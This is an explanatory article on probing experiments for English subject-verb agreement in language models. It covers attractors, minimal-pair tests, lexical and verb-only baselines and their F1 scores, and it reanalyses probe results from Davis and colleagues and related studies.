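# Verb-only and lexical baselines in probing experiments on subject-verb agreement

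## Agreement, probes and the need for a baseline

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal representations to test what information they contain. English subject-verb agreement, the rule behind *the key is* and *the keys are*, has long served as a test case. Agreement depends on sentence structure, so correct predictions from a probe suggest that the model represents some of that structure, but a classifier can also get many cases right from individual words. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with that of a lexical baseline, a predictor that may use the identity of one or more words but has no information about sentence structure.

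### Which noun controls the verb

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. The verb is plural because it agrees with *keys*, the head of the subject, which is the noun that the rest of *the keys to the cabinet* modifies. *Cabinet* is nearer to the verb but does not affect its form, so a predictor that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose *is*.

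Other simple position rules also fail. The first noun in the sentence is no more reliable than the last. In *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, an example from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), *smiles* agrees with the second noun, *officer*. Counting back a fixed number of words also fails because a subject can have modifiers of any length, and one example in Linzen and colleagues' paper has ten words between the subject noun and its verb. A predictor has to find the subject to choose the right form in every case.

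An attractor is a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. *Cabinet* is an attractor in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. *The keys to the cabinets are on the table* has no attractor, so the nearest-noun rule gives the right answer, but only because *cabinets* happens to be plural too. People also make mistakes with attractors, in both speech and comprehension.

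Attractors are rare in ordinary text. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, started with about 1.58 million Wikipedia sentences and kept the 71,704 (less than 5%) that had one to four attractors. A predictor could fail on all of these and still have a high average accuracy over the whole corpus.

### Comparing two verb forms

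The most direct way to test a language model on agreement is with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the form of the verb, one grammatical and one not, such as *The farmer near the parents smiles* and *The farmer near the parents smile*. The model assigns probabilities to words, and an item counts as correct if the grammatical version gets the higher probability. This test uses no probe, and *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a review of work on syntax in language models, treats behavioural tests of this kind and probing as separate paradigms.

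Researchers run the comparison in several ways. Linzen and colleagues gave a model the words up to the verb and compared the probabilities of the two forms as the next word. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of the two complete sentences, so the words after the verb also affected the result. In 2019, Goldberg's *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* adapted the test to BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Goldberg masked the verb and compared BERT's scores for the two forms in its place.

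The results show why sentences with attractors should be examined separately. Marvin and Linzen tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, on sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. It was right on 57% of them, which is close to chance, but its accuracy varied widely within this set. With two singular nouns, as in *the author next to the security guard smiles*, the network was right 85% of the time. When the subject was singular and the second noun was plural, it was right only 8% of the time, so it nearly always made the verb agree with the wrong noun. Human participants scored 85% on this construction overall. Goldberg later found the same figure for the smaller version of BERT, though he had to drop some of the sentences and warned against a strict comparison. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports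 that language models still appear to struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find hard.

A behavioural test measures a model's output. It does not show where or in what form the network stores the subject's grammatical number, so researchers use probes to investigate this.

### How a probing experiment runs

A language model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. This first vector is a static embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The model's layers then compute new vectors, called contextual representations, which can include information from other words. For example, *are* has the same static embedding in *the keys to the cabinet are* and *the key to the cabinet are*, but its contextual representations can differ because it follows *keys* in one and *key* in the other. In models that process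 text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and the Pythia family, only earlier words can affect a word's contextual representation, while in BERT later words can affect it too.

These vectors do contain number information, and at least some models use it. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed features associated with the plural from the vectors of plural subject nouns in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The model then produced singular verbs. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, both much larger, gave similar results.

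A probing experiment does not alter the vectors. It tests whether a classifier can recover a property from them. The agreement experiment of Wang and colleagues shows the usual order of work:

1. They took Pythia-410M and froze it, so that nothing in the model changed during the experiment.
2. They ran the opening of each sentence through the model, stopped just before the verb, and saved the vector of the last token at every layer. For *The keys to the cabinet*, that is the vector of *cabinet*, a list of 1,024 numbers.
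3. They labelled each vector singular or plural, according to the verb that followed in the original text.
4. They trained a linear classifier on the labelled vectors, with a separate one for each layer.
5. They scored the classifier on held-out sentences. There were 23,987 sentences for training and 5,998 for testing, and no sentence opening appeared in both sets.

The classifier in the fourth step has the form

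p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b)

where h is the vector, h̄ the average of the training vectors, and W and b are the weights and offsets that training adjusts. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two labels this comes down to multiplying each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight, adding up the products and checking which side of a threshold the sum falls on. Researchers favour such a simple classifier because it can do little work of its own. If it succeeds, the vector must already have contained something that predicts the label, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. That something need not be the number of the subject.

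Early work called such probes diagnostic classifiers. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained them to predict the verb's number from the internal states of an LSTM language model. The classifiers were far more accurate on sentences where the model later chose the right verb form. Using them to adjust the model's states slightly just after the subject raised the model's accuracy on a standard agreement test from 78.1% to 85.4%.

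### Predicting a verb's number and detecting an error

Two probing tasks recur in this literature. One is number prediction, which Linzen and colleagues introduced and which the experiment above uses. The input stops before the verb, and the classifier predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues trained an entire LSTM on this task, including its word vectors, rather than a probe on a frozen model. It made errors on 0.83% of the test items. They also trained an ordinary language model of the same type only to predict the next word, and its error rate was 6.78% when they compared its probabilities for the two verb forms.

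In the other task, error detection, the verb is visible and the classifier decides whether it agrees with its subject. In *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) extracted a contextual representation of every token in a sentence from each of twelve layers in five pre-trained models: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and GPT-2. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to mark every token as correct or as an agreement error. The training sentences came either from essays by learners of English or from Wikipedia edit histories, with 1,936 sentences in each case.

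| Test | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural comparison | *The keys to the cabinet* | probabilities of *are* and *is* |
| Number prediction | vector of *cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet* | singular or plural |
| Error detection | vector of *is* in *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* | error or no error |

Davis and colleagues stress that their error-detection probe gets one sentence at a time, with no indication of which word might be wrong. In the behavioural comparison, the model is given both forms of a minimal pair and only has to rank them. In principle, correct error detection requires identifying the verb and its subject, determining the number of each, and checking whether they match.

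The tasks also differ in which words a predictor can use if it has no information about sentence structure. In number prediction it can use only the words before the verb, while in error detection it can use the verb itself.

### Wikipedia sentences and templates

Most of the experiments draw on one of two collections of sentences. Linzen and colleagues built theirs from Wikipedia. They searched for sentences of fewer than 50 words with a present-tense verb, picked one verb at random where there were several, and recorded whether it was singular or plural. Because the label comes from the verb, nobody has to identify the subject to create an item, which made it easy to produce about 1.35 million of them. They set aside 90% for testing so that rare constructions would be well represented. They used an automatic parser only afterwards, to sort the test sentences by features such as the number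 of attractors.

Singular and plural subjects are not equally common in natural text. In this corpus 68% of the subjects are singular, so always answering "singular" is right 68% of the time. Selecting sentences from the corpus can change the proportions. Goldberg kept sentences with attractors and dropped those whose verb was *is* or *are*, because in some of them the words after the verb also reveal its number. Wang and colleagues used the resulting set of 29,985 sentences, in which only 33.1% of the verbs are singular, so the best constant answer is "plural".

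Marvin and Linzen generated their sentences from templates. A template is a sequence of slots, each with a list of words, and a program produces every combination. The simplest template has a determiner, a subject and a verb. Its ten subject nouns, in singular and plural, and seven verb phrases (*laughs*, *swims*, *smiles*, *is tall* and so on) yield 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 minimal pairs. Longer templates put a prepositional phrase or a relative clause between subject and verb, or join two verbs with *and*. The full collection has about 350,000 pairs and also covers reflexive pronouns and words such as *ever* that need a negation.

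Where a sentence has two nouns, the templates produce all four combinations of singular and plural. This keeps a model from scoring well by favouring the more frequent verb form, or by giving a plural verb to any sentence with several nouns. Marvin and Linzen checked the design with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The model scored 50% on sentences with a prepositional phrase or relative clause between subject and verb.

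This control restricts the tests to a very small vocabulary. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) note in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that such tests depend on a small set of verbs that researchers choose by hand, and Davis and colleagues count 13 target verbs in Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences. Researchers still use templates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of Pythia models, relies on them for agreement across a prepositional phrase, with nouns and verbs restricted to single tokens.

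### Scores and what to compare them with

Number-prediction studies mostly report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Error detection needs other measures, as the following example shows. Suppose a test contains 100 verbs, 50 of which disagree with their subjects, and a probe flags 45 verbs as errors. Of these, 40 are errors and 5 are false alarms, so the probe has missed 10 errors and correctly accepted 45 verbs.

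- Accuracy is (40 + 45) / 100 = 0.85.
- Precision, the share of flagged verbs that are errors, is 40 / 45 = 0.89.
- Recall, the share of errors that the probe flagged, is 40 / 50 = 0.80.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.84.

Counting the 900 other words in the same sentences, none of which is an error or was flagged, raises accuracy to 985 / 1,000, or 0.985, although the probe is no better at agreement. F1 stays at 0.84 because its formula leaves out the words that the probe correctly did not flag. Davis and colleagues, whose probe labels every token, report F1.

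These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. An accuracy of 90% would be far above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set of templates, but it would be unremarkable on Linzen and colleagues' full corpus, where a network that received only the nouns before the verb was about 95% accurate.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the size of the probe's lead depends heavily on the baseline. The probe reached 93% accuracy on held-out sentences. Always giving the more common answer scores 66.9% on the same sentences, 26 points lower. A lookup table that uses only the last token before the verb scores 84.7%, which reduces the lead to 8 points. Interpreting a probe's accuracy on agreement therefore requires knowing how well a predictor that ignores sentence structure could score on the same sentences.

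## How word identity can replace knowledge of the subject

A probe can score well on agreement without finding the subject, by using several kinds of information about words. The information available to it depends on whether the input includes the verb, what the labels mean, and how often each word occurs with each label.

### The shortcuts

The easiest shortcut is the verb's own form. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the word *are* is plural whatever its subject. A probe can predict the verb's number from the vector of *are* just by identifying the word. The same is true of *barks* and *bark*, so a memorised list of verb forms is enough.

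If the input stops before the verb, the nearest noun is usually a good guide to the verb's number. In most natural sentences that noun is the subject, as Hobbs and McCoy (2026) point out in *Collocational bootstrapping*. Even when it isn't, it may have the same number as the subject, as in *The dog in the park barks*. Other words between the subject and the verb can help too. In a Wikipedia sentence that begins *A chair created by a hobbyist as a gift to someone is*, *hobbyist*, *gift* and *someone* are all singular, like *chair*. Bhatt, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *How much complexity does an RNN architecture need to learn syntax-sensitive dependencies?*, measured the effect of such nouns on an LSTM trained to predict the verb's number. They compared sentences with a subject-verb distance of seven words and one attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject. Accuracy was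 90.4% when the attractor was the only noun in between, and 95.6% when there was also one noun that matched the subject.

Some nouns and verbs often occur together. In *The dogs on the couch bark*, a predictor trained on many examples of *dogs* with *bark* can choose the plural verb without identifying the subject, despite the attractor *couch*, because *couch* is not a plausible subject of *bark*. Success on sentences with attractors is therefore not proof that a predictor uses syntax unless the nouns are equally plausible as subjects.

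One form of a verb can also be much more common than the other. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* reports 30.8 million occurrences of *understand* and 1.4 million of *understands* in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. For *be*, the singular is more common, with 2.06 billion occurrences of *is* and 0.82 billion of *are*. A predictor that always prefers the more common form will be right about *The teachers near the student understand* and wrong about *The teacher near the students understands*. Early in training, small Pythia models behaved this way, almost always giving *is* a higher probability than *are*. After a few hundred training steps, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so they improved on plain plural subjects and got worse on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. They improved on all kinds of sentence only later.

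The last shortcut exists only in error detection. If *have* is an error in most of the training sentences that contain it, a probe can flag *have* wherever it occurs. Such a probe will catch the error in *The list of names have grown* but also flag *The lists have grown*, which is correct.

### What each design leaves open

| Input | What to predict | What word identity yields |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the verb | The verb's number | The answer, from the verb form alone |
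| Sentence with the verb | Correct or error; every form is equally often right and wrong | Chance from the verb form alone, but possibly more from noun and verb together |
| Sentence with the verb | Correct or error; some forms are wrong more often than others | Better than chance from the verb form alone |
| Words before the verb | The verb's number | Nothing from the verb; cues from the nearest noun, other nouns, and words such as *these* or *two* |
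| Words before the verb, and two forms to rank | The correct form | The same cues, plus a preference for the more common form |

For error detection, the value of the verb form can be calculated exactly. If a predictor sees only the form v, its best possible accuracy is

Σ P(v) × max(P(correct | v), P(error | v)),

where the sum runs over all verb forms. Suppose that *is* makes up 60% of the verbs and is wrong 30% of the time, while *are* makes up the other 40% and is wrong 80% of the time. Exactly half of all the verbs are then errors, since 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the labels look balanced. But a predictor that accepts every *is* and flags every *are* will be right in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74 of cases. Researchers have to balance the labels for each verb form, not just over the whole data set.

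Including both sentences of every minimal pair does not prevent a predictor from beating chance by using the verb alone. If someone made minimal pairs with *is* and *are* from Linzen and colleagues' corpus, where 68% of the subjects are singular, a predictor that accepted every *is* and flagged every *are* would be right 68% of the time. The subjects must also be half singular and half plural. Davis and colleagues' verb-only rule is cruder because it marks every verb as an error, whatever its form.

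Networks that predict a verb's number almost equally well can differ widely in how well they judge grammaticality. Bhatt and colleagues trained several types of recurrent network on Linzen and colleagues' corpus, once to predict the verb's number and once to judge whether a whole sentence was grammatical. The simplest network scored 97.7% on number prediction but 50.1% on the judgements, which is chance. An LSTM scored 98.6% and 95.8%. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that number prediction is easier partly because the input stops just before the verb, which may help the network locate clause boundaries. The simple network's failure on the judgements also reflects the difficulty of training such networks on long sequences, since a variant without that problem reached 86.0%.

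### A lookup table that fails on new pairs

A balanced design still leaves combinations of words. The eight training sentences on the left of this table are an invented example.

| Training sentence | Label | New combination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The dog barks* | correct | *The dog sleeps* | correct |
| *The dog bark* | error | *The dog sleep* | error |
| *The dogs bark* | correct | *The dogs sleep* | correct |
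| *The dogs barks* | error | *The dogs sleeps* | error |
| *The cat sleeps* | correct | *The cat barks* | correct |
| *The cat sleep* | error | *The cat bark* | error |
| *The cats sleep* | correct | *The cats bark* | correct |
| *The cats sleeps* | error | *The cats barks* | error |

In the training sentences, each noun and each verb form occurs once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one, so no single word predicts the label. A lookup table that stores each noun-verb pair with its label needs only eight entries to score 100%. The sentences on the right use the same words in new pairs. The lookup table has no entries for these pairs, so guessing would get four out of eight right on average. A predictor that had learned which nouns are singular and which verb forms go with them would get all eight right.

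Even that would not show that the predictor can find a subject, because each sentence has only one noun. A sentence such as *The dog near the dogs barks* would test this. If the lookup table uses the noun nearest to the verb, it will find the entry for *dogs barks* and wrongly report an error.

Real networks can behave like this table. Hobbs and McCoy trained small language models from scratch on 12,000 artificial sentences such as *the singer by the dancer sings*. All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun fitted the data equally well. They varied how strongly each verb was tied to particular subjects. When most verbs had one dominant subject, the models did well on familiar pairs, even with attractors, but were less accurate on new pairs. When all the permitted subjects were equally likely, the models handled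 new pairs but did badly when the other nouns differed from the subject in number. At a moderate level of predictability, they were almost perfect on new pairs with attractors. Co-occurrence can therefore also help a network learn the rule, by indicating which noun belongs with the verb.

### Frequent and rare verbs

In 2021 and 2022, several groups examined how much language models relied on particular words. Most studied BERT, which is far weaker than current models, so their figures are best treated as historical.

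Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) ran the most controlled of these experiments in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, which let them count how often each word and each pair of words had occurred in training. They then tested it with the verb hidden, as Goldberg had done. Some test sentences came from Wikipedia. Others were nonsense, made by putting random subjects and verbs into real sentences, as in *The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect*.

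BERT clearly did more than look up how often a subject and verb had occurred together. On Wikipedia sentences whose subject and verb had never occurred together in training, a table of pair frequencies was wrong half the time, while BERT was wrong only 8.8% of the time. For pairs that had occurred together, BERT's error rate was 3.3%. On the nonsense sentences, its error rates were 17.6% for new pairs and 15.6% for familiar ones.

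The frequency of the verb forms mattered much more. On nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other form, and 62.5% when the other form was at least 16 times as common. To test whether frequency was the cause, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put some back in controlled numbers, and trained new models. These models made fewer errors on more frequent verbs, even when both forms of the verb were equally common. When they kept the frequency of the correct form fixed and made the other form more common, errors increased.

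They also used two probes to find the source of the errors. One used the vector at the hidden verb's position to predict which number the sentence required. The other used the vector of a visible verb, with the subject hidden, to predict the number of that verb form. For rare verbs whose two forms were equally common, the probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's. This is consistent with a model that follows the agreement rule but has not learned whether a rare form is singular or plural. When one form was much more common than the other, the second probe did no worse, but BERT often chose the common form even when the sentence required the other. The number of the verb form could be recovered from BERT's vectors even where BERT's answer was inconsistent with it.

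Hand-picked verbs can hide such weaknesses. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* gives the example of a model that, after *The keys to the cabinet*, assigns a higher probability to *are* than to *is*, but also to *exists* than to *exist*. The model would get a perfect score on a test that uses only *be*, but 50% on a test with both verbs. Newman and his colleagues put about a thousand verbs into existing templates. With a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, the score of one version of BERT fell from 0.93 to 0.83, and GPT-2's from 0.96 to 0.76. In sentences such as *The boy knows the girls play*, GPT-2 fell from 0.89 to 0.65. Part of GPT-2's loss may come from ambiguity, since its input includes only the words before the verb and *The officer experience* could be the start of a longer noun phrase. But BERT, whose input includes the words on both sides of the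 verb, also lost accuracy. The models mostly chose the right ending for verbs to which they gave a high probability in the context. They did worst on low-probability verbs, with scores up to 40% lower.

The choice of verb can affect a probe as well as the model's predictions. In *Look at that!*, Chaves and Richter tested BERT on long sentences with several embedded clauses and found 80% accuracy for *be* but only 50% for *become*. They then applied a structural probe, which is meant to recover the syntactic links between words from a model's vectors. When a sentence ended in *the lawyer was upset*, replacing *was* with *becomes* or *seems* often changed the links that the probe found, although the structure was the same.

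### Meaningless sentences and surface rules

A model that relies on familiar word combinations should do worse on sentences that lack them. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) filled nine of Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words of the right category, as in *The passion that identifies the sellers binds*, and generated 10,000 sentences from each. Any noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor, meaning that its number was the opposite of the subject's. BERT remained accurate on most templates without an attractor, but its accuracy dropped close to the chance level of 50% on templates with one.

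That is much worse than in Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences, where BERT was wrong 16.8% of the time overall. The gap could be because Wei and colleagues replaced only the subject and the verb of a real sentence, while Lasri and colleagues replaced all the content words and put an attractor in every sentence of the difficult templates. Always following the nearest noun would have scored 0% on these templates, so that rule alone does not explain BERT's result.

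A second experiment changed one word at a time in sentences from Wikipedia. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the verb or a word close to it could reduce accuracy considerably, while replacing the subject made little difference. BERT's accuracy evidently depended partly on familiar word sequences around the verb, including words that have no bearing on agreement.

A different approach is to write down the simple rules and see how far they go. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, did this for French, though not for agreement with the subject. In *Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées* ("the offers that the directors have accepted"), the participle *acceptées* agrees with its object, *offres*. The researchers tried four rules for predicting whether the participle was singular or plural:

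- Copying the number of the first noun was right 69.5% of the time.
- Copying the number of the last noun before the participle was right 88.6% of the time.
- Copying the last word that showed number was right 60.3% of the time.
- Taking the more common number among the preceding words was right 70.0% of the time.

An LSTM language model scored 80.8%, lower than the last-noun rule. A Transformer, the type of network that BERT and GPT-2 use, scored 93.5%. Li and colleagues then sorted the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer. They also tested the Transformer after scrambling the words before the participle.

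| Rules that work | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

All four rules worked in almost half of the sentences, and all four failed in fewer than 5%, so the hard cases had little effect on the overall score. In those cases the LSTM did worse than chance, while the Transformer was still right 74.1% of the time but needed the word order to do so. Replacing words to make the sentences meaningless lowered the Transformer's overall score by less than one point, to 92.6%. Li and colleagues concluded that the Transformer, unlike the LSTM, had learned a substantial amount of syntax. A network can therefore have a high average score whether it mostly uses surface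 rules or goes well beyond them.

### Probes and nouns near the verb

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in structural probes, which are designed to recover syntax, on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and BERT-large. A structural probe learns a linear transformation of the word vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the sentence's syntactic tree. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary English sentences from the web, then tested whether they linked the verb to its subject in 80,000 generated sentences.

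A single prepositional phrase often caused errors in the probes. In a sentence like *The mouse by the cat moves*, they tended to link *moves* to *cat* as well as to *mouse*, and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. Adverbs between the subject and verb also reduced accuracy, although adverbs cannot be subjects. At a distance of three words, accuracy was already about 40 percentage points lower. The predictability of the words made little difference, so the probes were responding mainly to word position and not to familiar combinations.

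The errors were more frequent when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject. Such a noun helps number prediction, as Bhatt and colleagues found, because a predictor that picks the wrong noun still gives the right answer. But a probe that has to identify the subject itself is more likely to mistake this noun for it. A number-prediction score can therefore rise in the same sentences where a probe is more likely to confuse the two nouns.

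It is unclear how much of this comes from the language models. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most of the links in the probes' training sentences join neighbouring words, which may have taught the probes to prefer short links. The probes still recovered syntactic links far better than distances between the original vectors did.

### Invented nouns

The best recent evidence against a purely word-based account comes from nouns that never appeared with a verb in a model's training. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught two such nouns, *wug* and *wugs*, to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text. They added a vector for each noun and trained only these vectors. The model did not receive the nouns' spelling, so the final *s* could not reveal which one was plural.

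In the main condition, the two nouns appeared in the same captions, such as *Look at the* followed by the noun. Only the pictures differed, with one imaginary creature for *wug* and two for *wugs*. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the vectors on text that revealed the number, such as *One wug* and *Several wugs*. They tested agreement on 2,800 minimal pairs with zero to three attractors between subject and verb.

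Both models performed above chance (50%) at every number of attractors, including when they had learned the nouns only from pictures. They were less accurate than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4% with the main set of pictures, and 67.4% and 69.5% with two other sets. During training, the vector for *wug* moved towards those of real singular nouns, and the vector for *wugs* towards those of real plurals. Studdiford and Misra also trained linear probes for number on sentences with real nouns, before adding the invented ones. Shifting a model's internal vectors along a probe's direction changed the model's preference between verb forms, and this generally worked for the invented nouns too.

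A table of noun-verb pairs could not produce these results, because it would have no entries for *wug* or *wugs*. The nearest-noun rule would fail on every sentence with an attractor. A rule that matches the verb to the first noun would still work, because the subject was always the first noun in the sentence. The models must have learned the number of the new nouns in a form they can use with familiar verbs. However, sentences with another noun before the subject would be needed to show that the models can tell which noun is the subject.

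## The verb-only rule in probes that detect agreement errors

In error detection the verb is part of the input, so a baseline has to show how well a predictor can do without the subject. Davis and colleagues' verb-only rule flags every verb as an error and accepts all other words. This is about the simplest baseline possible. It needs no training, and its score depends only on how many verbs and errors the test sentences contain.

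### Training and test sentences

To isolate agreement errors, Davis and colleagues corrected every other kind of mistake in the learner essays and Wikipedia edits, then kept the sentences that still had an error. The Wikipedia edits yielded about 233,000 such sentences, from which they drew five samples of 1,936 to match the learner data.

For testing they used Marvin and Linzen's templates, with the two sentences of each minimal pair as separate items. These 252,520 sentences are much shorter than the training sentences, at 5 to 14 words on average against 24 to 27. Half of them contain no errors, whereas every training sentence contains at least one. A probe trained only on sentences with errors might well flag too many verbs in the test.

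### The score of the rule

Suppose that there are N test sentences with k verbs each, and that half of the sentences contain exactly one error. The rule flags all kN verbs, of which N/2 are errors. Its precision is therefore (N/2) / (kN) = 1/(2k). Its recall is 1, because it never misses an error. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2 × 1/(2k) × 1 / (1/(2k) + 1) = 2 / (2k + 1).

| Verbs per sentence | Example | Precision | F1 |
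|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The farmer near the parents smiles* | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | *The farmer that the parents love swims* | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | *The manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows* | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Davis and colleagues give 0.30 for three verbs, probably because they used an average of 2.8 verbs and not because of a rounding slip. Only one template has more than two verbs, and it joins two long verb phrases with *and*. Some of these phrases contain a second verb, such as *watch* or *playing*, so the sentences have two to four verbs, or 2.8 on average. Putting 2.8 into the formula gives 0.30.

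Over all the templates, the rule has an F1 of 0.43. The paper's sentence counts give the same figure, since 126,260 of about 460,600 verbs are errors, which makes the precision 0.274. By the same counts, sentences with an object relative clause, like *The farmer that the parents love swims*, make up 71% of the test set, and simple sentences like *The author laughs* only 0.1%, so any overall score mainly reflects performance on object relative clauses.

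### What the probes scored

The table lists the best layer for each model. XLNet appears twice because Davis and colleagues ran it both from left to right and with access to the words on both sides.

| Model | Learner data: F1 (layer) | Wikipedia data: mean F1 (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 (9) | 0.89 (10) |
| BERT | 0.89 (12) | 0.73 (12) |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 (5) | 0.70 (5) |
| XLNet, both directions | 0.59 (6) | 0.51 (6) |
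| XLNet, left to right | 0.48 (3) | 0.43 (3) |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 (6) | 0.48 (6) |
| Verb-only rule | 0.43 | 0.43 |

ELECTRA probably leads because its original training was close to error detection. Another model replaced some of the words in a sentence with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA had to find them. BERT and RoBERTa mostly learned to predict hidden words, although about 1.5% of the tokens in their training were replacements. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word.

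GPT-2's small lead over the rule means little. On learner data, ten of its twelve layers scored below 0.43, one scored 0.43 and one scored 0.45. Picking the best of twelve layers by test score favours the probe, since some layers will score higher by chance.

BERT's scores rose steadily with depth. With learner data, the probe scored 0.40 on layer 1, 0.50 on layer 6, 0.74 on layer 8 and 0.89 on layer 12. Davis and colleagues relate this to a finding by Lasri, Pimentel and others, who removed number information from BERT's noun vectors. Removing it harmed agreement only up to layer 8, which suggests that BERT has copied the noun's number to other positions by then. RoBERTa's scores instead peaked at layer 5 and were between 0.65 and 0.74 from layer 7 onwards.

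The rise in the probe's accuracy across BERT's layers is better evidence that it uses context than its lead over the verb-only rule. The verb's form should be easy to recover from the first layers, where the verb's vector contains little information from other words. If the form were enough, the probe should have done well there too. It did no better than the rule until about layer 5, so most of its later success must come from context that BERT added to the verb's vector.

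Training on Wikipedia edits lowered the best score of every model except GPT-2, and BERT's fell the most, by 0.16. Davis and colleagues suggest that learner essays may resemble the templates more closely, and they conclude that the models do not encode agreement errors robustly. That conclusion needs some care, because both probes received the same BERT vectors for the test sentences, and those vectors contained enough information for a linear probe to score 0.89. The probes differed in their training data, and training on the Wikipedia sentences produced weights that worked less well on the templates.

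On the other kinds of error in the learner essays, probes on BERT and ELECTRA had an average F1 of only 0.04, so they were not general detectors of bad English. The probes also never flagged a noun, although in *The authors laughs* the error could equally be in *authors*. They had at least learned to flag only verbs, which the verb-only rule does by definition.

### Beating the rule without finding the subject

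The rule uses each token's word class but does not distinguish between verbs. A predictor can therefore beat it by recognising verbs that are never wrong. Davis and colleagues do not examine this possibility. The calculations below are not theirs, but use their sentence counts and Marvin and Linzen's word lists.

Sentences like *The bankers knew the officer smiles* have two verbs, so the verb-only rule has an F1 of 0.40 on them. The first verb is always *said*, *thought* or *knew*. These three can never be agreement errors, because English past-tense verbs other than *was* and *were* have the same form with every subject. A rule that skips them and flags every other verb has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, without using any noun. A probe could easily learn this rule, because such past-tense verbs are never agreement errors in the training data either.

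The templates with relative clauses allow a similar rule, because their main and embedded verbs come from different lists. The main verbs are *laugh*, *swim*, *smile* and *be* for people, and *be*, *bring* and *interest* for things. The embedded verbs are *like*, *admire*, *hate* and *love*. (*Like* is also a main verb, but only in the long sentences joined by *and*.) In sentences such as *The officers that love the skater smile*, only the main verb is ever wrong, so skipping the four embedded verbs raises F1 from 0.40 to 0.67 on this construction too.

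Verb lists are almost useless over the whole test set. In half of the sentences with an object relative clause, the verb under test is the main verb, and in the other half it is the embedded one. A rule that skips embedded verbs scores 0.67 on the main-verb half and 0 on the embedded-verb half. The form of the verb doesn't help to predict errors either, because the templates balance singular and plural subjects. The best possible list of verb forms would raise the overall score only from 0.430 to 0.433. BERT's 0.89 therefore cannot come from the verb alone, though a score of 0.6 on one construction with two verbs could.

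A probe that uses context may still not use the subject, however. In the templates where two verbs share a subject, as in *The senator smiles and laugh*, the first verb is always right, so a probe could score 1.0 by comparing the verbs, without any information about *senator*.

Simple rules about nouns do better still. One such rule flags a present-tense verb if its number differs from that of the nearest noun before it. It makes no mistakes on simple sentences but scores 0.50 when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb. Its F1 over the whole test set is about 0.58. A rule that compares every present-tense verb with the first noun in the sentence has an F1 of about 0.69.

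Both rules score far above 0.43, which changes the interpretation of several results. The two-directional XLNet's 0.59 is well above the verb-only rule but no better than matching the verb to the nearest noun. With Wikipedia data, RoBERTa's 0.70 and BERT's 0.73 are close to the first-noun rule's score. These averages give no reason to prefer a more syntactic explanation, though they don't prove that the probes followed the rules, since the probes could have made quite different mistakes. ELECTRA with either kind of training data, and BERT and RoBERTa with learner data, score well above both rules.

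### Falling below the rule with real information

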